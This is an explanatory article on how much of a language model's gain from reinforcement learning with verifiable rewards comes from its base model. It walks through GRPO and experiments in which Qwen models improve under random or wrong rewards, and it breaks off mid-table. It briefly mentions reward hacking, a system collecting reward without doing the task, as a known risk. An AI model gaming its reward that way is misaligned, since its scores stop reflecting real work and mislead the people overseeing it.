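# How Much of a Language Model's Gain from Reinforcement Learning Comes from Its Base Model

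## What does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards do to a pretrained model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the correct ones become more likely. Many recent "reasoning" models, which write out long solutions before giving a final answer, are trained this way, and their scores on mathematics tests have often risen by tens of percentage points. But the model has already learned from a very large body of text, including mathematics, before RLVR begins. Its score afterward therefore reflects both the rewards and the earlier training, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

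### The stages of one model's history

The stages of training are unusually easy to see in OLMo 3 7B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published copies of the model saved during training. (The 7B stands for 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested each copy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

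Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge general collection of text. OLMo 3 7B scored 0.1% after this first stage. It scored 35.7% after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated mixture rich in mathematics, code and task data. One more stage produced the released base model, which scored 51.2%. A base model is a model at this point, before it has been tuned to follow instructions or trained with reinforcement learning.

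So the score rose about fifty points before the first reward. The 0.1% calls for some caution, though, because a model that rambles and never states its answer in a form the program can read will score close to zero however much mathematics it has learned. Kou and colleagues give a similar warning about another base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored only 10.8% with one project's prompt template.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example answers and train the base model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining but on a far smaller, more targeted set of texts. If the examples are worked solutions, usually generated by another reasoning model, this is called fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The "Think" version of OLMo 3 7B was trained this way, with a round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better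 and worse answers) before reinforcement learning. Its score was already 90.0% when reinforcement learning began, and rose only to 91.0%. The alternative, called zero-RL, is to apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model without fine-tuning it first. A version of OLMo 3 trained this way improved from about 52% to about 85%.

RLVR differs from everything before it in where the training text comes from. Up to and including fine-tuning, the model learns from text that somebody or something else wrote. Under RLVR it learns from its own answers, and nobody shows it a correct solution. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a primer on the subject, point out how far this is from classical reinforcement learning, where a system often starts from random behaviour and has to stumble on something good. A language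 model starts with strong habits, some of them good, and the training moves probability around among the answers it is already inclined to give. (Whether it can do more than that is in dispute.)

"Verifiable" applies only to the final answer, as one of their test questions shows. Problem 4 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination is to find the number of ordered pairs of integers $(x, y)$, both between −100 and 100 inclusive, with $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include $(0, 0)$, so the answer is $51 + 67 - 1 = 117$. The checker compares only the model's final number with 117. A solution that reaches 117 through faulty reasoning therefore earns 1, while a sound one with an error in the last addition earns 0.

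### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most popular algorithm for RLVR. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

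A step begins with sampling. The current model writes $G$ answers to each question, and each such answer is a rollout. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, whose experiments started much of the debate over base models, drew 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, so 1,024 at a time. The checker gives rollout $i$ its reward $r_i$, which is 1 or 0. GRPO then turns the reward into an advantage:

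$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts for that one question, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (This follows Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, who divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. With $G - 1$ the values come out at +1.68 and −0.56.) The advantages always sum to zero within a group, here 4 × 1.73 against 12 × 0.58. Their size depends on how hard the question is for the model:

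| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If only one of the 16 answers succeeds, or only one fails, that answer gets a big push. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero, every advantage counts as zero, and the question has no effect on the model in that step. A base model that never solves a problem therefore gains nothing from practising it under this kind of reward.

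As Chen and colleagues note, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the lines of a solution that earned the reward from the rest. If the correct answers to a question also tend to open by restating it, training reinforces the restating along with the algebra.

Next comes the update. Write $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, after the question $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{i,<t}$. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the same probability under the model that wrote the rollouts. Their ratio measures how far the model has moved on that token since sampling:

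$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The algorithm changes $\theta$ in the direction that increases

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The clip function returns $\rho_{i,t}$ if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. Shao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

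Suppose the old model gave probability 0.50 to a token in one of the four correct answers, with advantage +1.73. If an update lifts the probability to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the token's contribution to $J$ rises from 1.73 to 1.91. At 0.60 the ratio is 1.2 and the contribution is 2.08. At 0.65 the unclipped product would be 2.25, but the clipped one stays at 2.08. The objective takes the smaller of the two, so raising the probability further adds nothing to $J$. For a token in a wrong answer, lowering the probability stops increasing $J$ once the ratio reaches 0.8. Because of the minimum, the clip limits movement only in the direction the reward favours. If the token from the correct answer has instead dropped to 0.35, its contribution is the unclipped 1.21, and the full gradient still pushes its probability back up.

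Right after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. It can take effect only when the algorithm makes several updates on one batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues split their 1,024 rollouts into mini-batches of 128, which makes eight updates per batch, and the ratios have drifted from 1 by the second update. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update after each round of sampling, so the clip had no effect there. This difference becomes important when the rewards are random.

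Published versions of GRPO vary in other ways too, so two papers that use the name may be describing rather different procedures. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy, while Shao and colleagues set its weight to zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using $\varepsilon = 10$ in one training stage. With that setting, a token can become eleven times as likely before the clip acts, and the lower bound of −9 has no effect. The paper reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

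### The models and the tests

Much of the evidence comes from a few small open models, most of them from 2024. The dates in this table are from the technical reports, except for the OLMo models, whose names include a month and year.

| Family | Developer | Date | Version | MATH-500 before RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7B base | 49.4% |
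| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2024 | 7B base | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | December 2024 | 7B base | 41.6% |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | October 2025 | 7B base | 51.2% |

The OLMo 3 score in the last row is from Kou and colleagues, and the others are from Shao and colleagues. The two groups used different prompts, so the last row is only loosely comparable with the rest. The Llama model in the table is instruction-tuned and so not strictly a base model, though Shao and colleagues also trained the plain 8B version. Qwen2.5-Math is a variant of Qwen2.5 built for mathematics. The Allen Institute publishes the OLMo models' training data, so anyone can check what they were trained on.

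These models are old by the standards of the field. Alibaba has since released Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Kou and colleagues measured the 9B base model of Qwen3.5 at 88.1% on MATH-500, which leaves little room for reinforcement learning to improve the score.

MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a larger collection of problems from algebra, number theory, calculus and other fields. The other common tests come from two competitions. AMC problems, from the American Mathematics Competitions, range from algebra to combinatorics and geometry. AIME, the invitational exam that the 117 problem came from, is harder and has few problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies zero-RL to a model with a trillion parameters, counts 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, or 30 a year. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points on a single year's exam, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues average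 eight attempts per problem on AMC and AIME, which makes the results somewhat steadier, but a difference of a few points on AIME still means very little.

### Why the base model became an issue

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and raised its MATH score modestly, from 46.8% to 51.7%. In January 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO to train a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any supervised fine-tuning first. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to enclosing the reasoning in the required tags. After 10,400 steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, up from 15.6% at the start of training.

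DeepSeek deliberately skipped the fine-tuning. (DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model, had a longer schedule that alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.) DeepSeek hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored, and that unrestricted reinforcement learning would let new patterns emerge. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the outcome as the model's "self-evolution", with an "aha moment" in which the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model reconsidered its steps. If that reading is right, the reasoning came from the reinforcement learning. The 62-point gain is not enough to establish this, because it could also come from training that made the model reliably use abilities it already had from pretraining.

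Few outside groups could repeat the experiment at DeepSeek's scale, so they used smaller models, mostly Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a sensible choice because it has open weights, scores well before reinforcement learning, and is small enough that one of Shao and colleagues' training runs takes about a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Shao and colleagues describe it as the "de facto choice" for RLVR research by June 2025 and list ten recent papers whose conclusions are based mainly on it.

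Base models respond differently to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers by coin flip instead of checking them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when answers were checked. Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

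## What happens when the rewards are random, wrong or only check the format?

The coin flip was one of five rewards that Shao and colleagues compared in June 2025. Other groups had recently found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially after RLVR on a single labelled question, or on questions with no labels at all. Shao and colleagues wanted to know where the training signal in those experiments came from, and how poor a reward could get before training stopped working. They kept the algorithm and its settings fixed and changed the rule that scores each answer 1 or 0.

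They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or even negative correlation with the correctness of the answer. There was good reason to expect such rewards to do harm. Chen and colleagues point out that in older reinforcement learning research spurious signals go along with poor generalisation, and that accidental ones can lead to reward hacking, where a system collects the reward without doing the task. (Researchers have also added them on purpose, to make a system explore more.)

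### The five rewards

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Each run lasted 300 steps. At 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, that makes 307,200 rollouts and 2,400 updates to the model. The five rules were:

- Ground truth: a rollout earns 1 if its final answer is correct. This is ordinary RLVR.
- Majority vote: before training, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong, for the whole run. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the label.
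- Format: a rollout earns 1 if it contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a final answer. The content of the box makes no difference.
- Random: a rollout earns 1 with a fixed probability $\gamma$, whatever it contains. The main runs used $\gamma = 0.5$.
- Incorrect: the labels again come from the majority vote, but only questions with a wrong label stay in the training set. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the wrong label.

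The problem about ordered pairs from the previous section makes the differences concrete. Its answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, and anyone who forgets that both counts include $(0, 0)$ will get 118. Suppose 30 of the base model's 64 attempts end in 118 and only 20 in 117, so that 118 becomes the label. Four rollouts would then earn the following:

| Rollout ends with | Ground truth | Majority vote | Format | Random | Incorrect |
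|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 in a box | 1 | 0 | 1 | coin flip | 0 |
| 118 in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 | coin flip | 1 |
| 51 in a box | 0 | 0 | 1 | coin flip | 0 |
| no final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | coin flip | 0 |

Majority vote and incorrect rewards agree here because the most common answer is wrong. If the most common answer had been 117, the correct one, majority vote would have given the same rewards as ground truth, and the incorrect run would have dropped the question.

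The "incorrect" reward therefore goes to only one wrong answer, the one the model was already most inclined to give. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025), which studies contamination (test questions or their answers in a model's training data), adds a harsher variant called the inverted reward. It gives 0 to every correct answer and 1 to all the others, so both 118 and 51 in the table would earn 1.

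### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The base model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues report the gains after 300 steps and, in a separate analysis, the accuracy after 150. The 300-step scores below are the starting score plus the reported gain.

| Reward | Score after 150 steps | Score after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | +27.1 |
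| Incorrect | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 |

The majority-vote result is the least surprising, since the majority answer will often be right when the model already solves half of such problems. The incorrect-reward result is much stranger, because that run never rewarded a correct answer (assuming the dataset's answers are right) and still came within five points of ordinary RLVR.

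Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for this. The first is that many wrong labels are close to the true value, so a rollout that earns the reward may consist mostly of sound reasoning, like the solution that ends in 118. The second is that the model can match a label only if it finishes and states an answer that the checker can read, so the incorrect reward partly acts as a format reward. Both are plausible, but the accuracy figures can't distinguish between them.

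At least part of the gain from the format reward may come from making answers readable to the checker. Before training, the checker could read only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, making them all readable would raise the score from 49.4% to about 62.6%. That 13-point increase is almost the whole gain at step 300, but it is not enough to explain the 71.4% score at step 150. The assumption is also generous, because an answer that never reaches a readable conclusion is probably less likely to be right.

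I would not rely on the format run's apparent decline, or on the exact order of the bottom two rows. In an earlier release, Shao and colleagues reported gains after 150 steps of 28.8 points with ground-truth rewards, 24.6 with incorrect rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with format rewards.

The table implies 15.6 for random rewards and 22.0 for format rewards at the same point. Some of the difference may come from smoothing, since the final scores average ten training steps, and some may come from ordinary variation between runs. One pass over 500 problems also has a standard error of about two points at these scores. Ground-truth rewards rank above incorrect rewards in every set of figures, but the order of random and format rewards changes.

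The 49.4% starting score is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official and standardised evaluations, and they question whether the starting scores are fair. A higher starting score would reduce every gain in the table by the same amount, so the differences between the rewards would not change.

As the tests get harder, the pattern holds at first and then mostly disappears. For AMC, the text of the 2025 version lists gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect and random rewards. These figures match the MATH-500 gains to the decimal, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the only safe conclusion is that AMC scores also rose. On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, format rewards 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each, or about three problems.

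On AIME 2025, ground truth rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, at best a little more than one problem. The 2025 exam appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. Shao and colleagues speculate that its questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so rewards that only bring out existing knowledge help little. The pattern would look much the same if the 2024 exam had been in the training data.

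The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, started at 36.2% on MATH-500 and also improved with all five rewards. The random reward took more than 100 steps to have an effect, compared with fewer than 50 for the others, and it added only 4.9 points on AMC.

### Changing the odds of a random reward

A 50% chance of reward is an arbitrary choice, so Shao and colleagues repeated the random run with the reward probability $\gamma$ set to 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing changed, as expected from the GRPO formula when every rollout in a group earns 0. All the other settings eventually raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Accuracy fluctuated for a while before it climbed, then stayed high.

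In the run with a reward probability of 0.001, each step has 1,024 rollouts, so about one answer per step earns a reward, and in roughly a third of steps none does. When one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward, its advantage is +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The remaining 63 questions in that step have no effect. Over 250 steps, about 250 of the 256,000 answers earn a reward, all by chance, and the model still ends up far better at MATH-500.

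The reward carries no information about which answers are right at any value of $\gamma$, so the improvement has to come from another part of the procedure. Shao and colleagues trace it to GRPO's clipping.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same rewards and settings: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one of which had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the direction of the MATH-500 result for three of them, where "None" means the score stayed flat or fell.

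| Model | Before RLVR | Ground truth | Majority vote | Format | Incorrect | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | gain | gain | gain | gain | no clear gain |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | gain | none | none | none | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | gain | gain | none | none | none |

Qwen2.5-7B gained an average of 30.6 points across the ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect rewards, more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. But the random reward did not clearly help Qwen2.5-7B or its 1.5B version. Even among Alibaba's models, only the two built for mathematics clearly gained from random rewards.

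The gains outside Qwen were much smaller. Both OLMo models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with ground truth. The fine-tuned OLMo lost accuracy when the reward checked only the format or matched a wrong label. Majority vote failed for the OLMo base model probably because a model that scores 9.0% produces a wrong majority label for most questions. The same reward is nearly as good as ground truth for Qwen2.5-Math but close to noise for OLMo 2.

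Models from the same family tended to respond similarly to spurious rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data. They also found that smaller models were less likely to benefit, and conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining that the rewards can bring out. These runs don't directly test either explanation, because the families differ in many ways besides their data.

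Other runs started from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's finished versions of the two 7B base models, barely improved with any reward, including ground truth. Shao and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already saturated these models. Tülu 3 8B, a Llama 3.1 model also trained with RLVR, still gained a little on MATH-500 from ground-truth rewards. The Qwen Instruct results are what we would expect if the base models' gains came from habits that training can bring out only once, but a limit on what this recipe can teach would produce the same results.

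### Two methods developed on Qwen

Test-time reinforcement learning and one-example reinforcement learning, both from April 2025, had produced impressive results on Qwen models with very little supervision. Shao and colleagues ran both methods on all ten of their models.

Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The label for each question is the majority vote of the model's current answers, so it can change as the model changes. The majority-vote reward above uses separate training questions and labels fixed in advance, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. One-example reinforcement learning trains repeatedly on a single question with a correct label.

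Both methods improved the Qwen models. Training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on the full labelled set. With few exceptions, neither improved the Llama or OLMo models.

Some of that failure may be due to the set-up. Shao and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters for test-time training instead of tuning them for each new model. In the one-example runs they used the same question for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models might need different ones. They also left out the entropy term, an addition to the objective that keeps a model's answers varied. These choices can matter a lot. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in their one-example run, while the inventors' own trained copy of the same model scored 71.2%. The tests show that the published recipes do not carry over unchanged to other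 model families, but not whether careful tuning would make them work on Llama or OLMo.

### What a gain on Qwen is worth

The evidence for a new reward is the gain it adds beyond a random reward under the same settings. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding answers by coin flip raises the MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, so a 22-point gain from a new label-free reward would be little evidence for it, though it would have looked strong before these experiments. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so a small margin over the coin flip could easily be luck. On this model, one-example training beats the coin flip by 4.6 points and majority vote beats it by 5.7.

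The same caution applies to any paper whose evidence comes only from Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues also warn more broadly about the many recent papers that draw their conclusions mainly or only from Qwen models. Their warning doesn't refute those papers, because an informative reward can look no better than noise on a model that improves with almost anything. Testing a second model family helps because an uninformative reward usually does nothing on Llama 3 or OLMo 2, so a gain there is much less likely to be accidental. In the summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and routinely using spurious rewards as a control.

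Shao and colleagues became more confident in their conclusion between versions. In June 2025 they hypothesised that RLVR "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining", left the mechanism to future work, and advised that research should "possibly" be validated on diverse models. In the abstract of February 2026, they present the clipping bias as the explanation, drop the "possibly", and say that the large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The weak AIME 2025 results support that statement. The other evidence is that code reasoning (writing Python and its supposed output although no code runs) became more common in the answers as the scores rose.

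## What changes in the answers of a model trained on meaningless rewards?

Shao and colleagues compared answers, as well as test scores, from before and after training with meaningless rewards. Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 already contained Python, though no prompt asked for code. Code reasoning became more common during training, and they argue that this increase explains much of the rise in scores.

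### Writing a program and predicting its output

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the distance formula, substituted the coordinates, and then wrote a short Python program to compute `math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)`. After the program it gave the output as 10.816653826391969, although no computer had run the code. The model predicted those digits token by token, as it predicts words, and they are correct to fourteen decimal places.

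The question required an exact form, though, so the model went back to ordinary algebra and got $\sqrt{36 + 81} = \sqrt{117} = 3\sqrt{13}$. This answer is correct, and the program contributed at most a check.

The predicted output can also be wrong. When asked for the base-six equivalent of 999, the model wrote a standard conversion program but gave its output as 4323 instead of the correct 4343. Shao and colleagues then replaced 999 with 1000, 998 and 100. The model wrote much the same program each time and got all three right.

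Rewording the question had a bigger effect. Shao and colleagues described 999 objects and asked how to write that quantity using only the digits 0 to 5, which is the same problem. The model stopped writing code and worked through the divisions in words. It got 999 and 998 right but 100 wrong, so it did better on 999 without code.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math saw many worked solutions with code during pretraining, and that it writes code when a question resembles those texts. That would explain why the model kept writing code when a question's numbers were changed but stopped when its wording was changed. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and they did not look at the pretraining data.

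### Code and correct answers

To measure the habit, Shao and colleagues counted every answer that contained the word "python". Four of the ten models they studied wrote code before training:

| Model | Answers with code | Correct, with code | Correct, without code | Number of answers without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 232 |
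| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 39 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 10 |

The 2025 paper gives three values for the 28.0% figure in the first row: 35.0% in its table of these results, 28.0% in its introduction and 29% in an appendix. Only 28.0% matches the model's starting score of 49.4%, which is 247 correct answers out of 500. Code appeared in 325 answers, and 60.9% of those, or 198, were correct. That leaves 49 correct answers among the other 175, or 28.0%. The remaining rows all agree with their models' starting scores.

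The two Qwen2.5-Math models did far better with code than without it, while the other two did worse with it. The figures for answers without code are unreliable in the last two rows, where they come from 39 and 10 questions. The comparison doesn't show that code caused the difference, since a model may write code mostly on questions it finds easier anyway.

During training, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under every reward except the random one. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. Under ground-truth rewards, it later fell as the model's plain-language answers improved, and by step 150 it was 47.4%, lower than before training.

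### Where the extra correct answers came from

Shao and colleagues then sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before training and whether it used code after 150 steps. The table below converts their percentages into numbers of questions and shows the net change in correct answers within each group. Some group sizes in their charts for the incorrect and random runs are misprints, but the correct sizes follow from the totals.

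| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | All questions | Language to code | Code to language | Language both times | Code both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47.4% | +144 | +36 | +32 | +62 | +14 |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | +135 | +68 | +14 | +29 | +24 |
| Format | 93.2% | +110 | +83 | −2 | +8 | +21 |
| Incorrect | 86.0% | +121 | +71 | +4 | +18 | +28 |
| Random | 82.0% | +78 | +64 | +7 | +16 | −9 |

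With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers (82%) came from questions where the model had switched from natural language to code. With ground-truth rewards, the share was 25%. Shao and colleagues report an average of 58.3% over all five rewards. The average for the format, incorrect and random rewards alone is 72%.

This method counts every improvement on those questions as an effect of the switch, including any that had another cause. A rough calculation suggests there were other causes. If training had made the model use code on every question and changed nothing else, so that it still got 60.9% of its code answers right, its score would have risen by 11.5 points. The actual gains at step 150 were 15.6 points with random rewards, 22.0 with format rewards and 24.2 with incorrect rewards. More code could therefore account for most of the random-reward gain but only about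 half of each of the other two. The estimate assumes that code works equally well on the questions the model previously answered in words, which may not be true.

The run with ground-truth rewards is the clearest sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't need code. The model answered 103 questions in plain language both before and after training, and its accuracy on them rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. Shao and colleagues take the falling use of code in this run as a sign that accurate rewards teach the model something real. But many of the early plain-language answers may have failed for a shallow reason that training can fix quickly, such as never reaching a conclusion.

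Qwen2.5-7B moved in the opposite direction, writing less code after training with ground-truth, majority-vote or incorrect rewards. Questions on which it switched from code to language accounted for 93.9% of its average gain. This is weak evidence that the switch caused the gain, because the model started with code in 92.2% of its answers. Once training had moved it away from code, almost any improvement would fall in that group. Again, the switch can't explain the whole gain, because the model's average score after training with these rewards was about 72%, above the 61.5% it originally got in plain language.

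The fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote less code only when trained on ground-truth or majority-vote rewards. When trained on format or incorrect rewards, it kept writing code, which it was bad at, and its accuracy fell.

### Forcing the model to write code

All of this evidence is correlational, so Shao and colleagues also changed the use of code directly. In their simplest test, which involved no training, they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

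| Model | Answers with code before | Normal score | Score with forced opening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
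| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |

Starting each answer with one particular sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, nearly as much as 150 steps of training with random rewards did. This is good evidence that much of the improvement did not require teaching the model anything. The Llama results show that the sentence does not improve every model's mathematics.

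This is weaker evidence that code itself was responsible. Qwen2.5-7B already used code on all but 39 questions, and it got 24 of those 39 right. If the forced opening had only turned those 39 answers into code, and every one had then been wrong, the score would have dropped by 4.8 points. It dropped by 19.4, so the opening must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps by making the model start on a program before it had worked out what to compute. Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain could likewise have little to do with code. Shao and colleagues got an even higher score from this model, 68.8%, by putting a block of meaningless Latin filler text in front of each question.

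The second test trained the models with a reward of 1 for any rollout containing the word "python" and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, although the reward doesn't depend on mathematics. The reward soon stops having any effect, because a question gives GRPO no training signal when all 16 answers earn the same reward.

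The other models improved little with the Python reward. Those that never write code earn 0 on every answer, so their results give almost no evidence about whether code would help them. The forced opening is the better test for Llama and OLMo 2 because it at least made them try to write code.

### Forbidding code

Shao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, combining some of the earlier rewards with a ban on code. A rollout earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". They report results for the format, incorrect and ground-truth rewards over about 60 training steps.

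The format reward had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B while raising its code use to 93.2%, but it no longer improved the model once code was banned. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the paper's explanation.

The incorrect reward, however, raised the MATH-500 score as much with code forbidden as with code allowed. On the harder AMC and AIME problems, the ban reduced its benefit but did not remove it. Ground-truth rewards also still helped under the ban.

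The result for incorrect rewards conflicts with the sorting of questions above, where 71 of the 121 additional correct answers came from switches to code. I trust the ban on code more, because sorting the questions shows only which changes happened together, while the ban removes code and leaves the gain on MATH-500 intact. Under incorrect rewards, the model could evidently raise its score either by switching to code or in some other way.

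Shao and colleagues suggest that one such route is avoiding repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models get stuck repeating the same text more often than Llama 3 or OLMo 2 do, but their answers with code often don't have this problem. To test the idea, they gave a reward of 0 to any rollout in which some string appeared more than ten times and 1 to all others. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but it did little for the other models or harmed them. Code may therefore appear to help partly because a model writing a program is less likely to get stuck repeating itself, though no experiment separates this effect from any other benefit of code.

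Banning code helped the models that were bad at it. Under the ban, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model's accuracy rose 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward, instead of falling. The ban itself supplies useful information, because it pushes the model away from a method that was failing. A coin-flip reward would also stop being random under the ban, because only answers without code could earn it.

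### Gains without a change in code

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later measured code use in Qwen2.5-7B under the same kinds of reward. They trained the model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using mathematics problems in one set of runs and logic puzzles in another. They tested the puzzle-trained models on held-out puzzles from the SynLogic collection.

| Reward | MATH-500: answers with code | MATH-500: score | SynLogic: answers with code | SynLogic: score |
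|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.1% | 40.8% | 57.3% | 1.5% |
| Ground truth | 12.4% | 71.0% | 21.7% | 42.6% |
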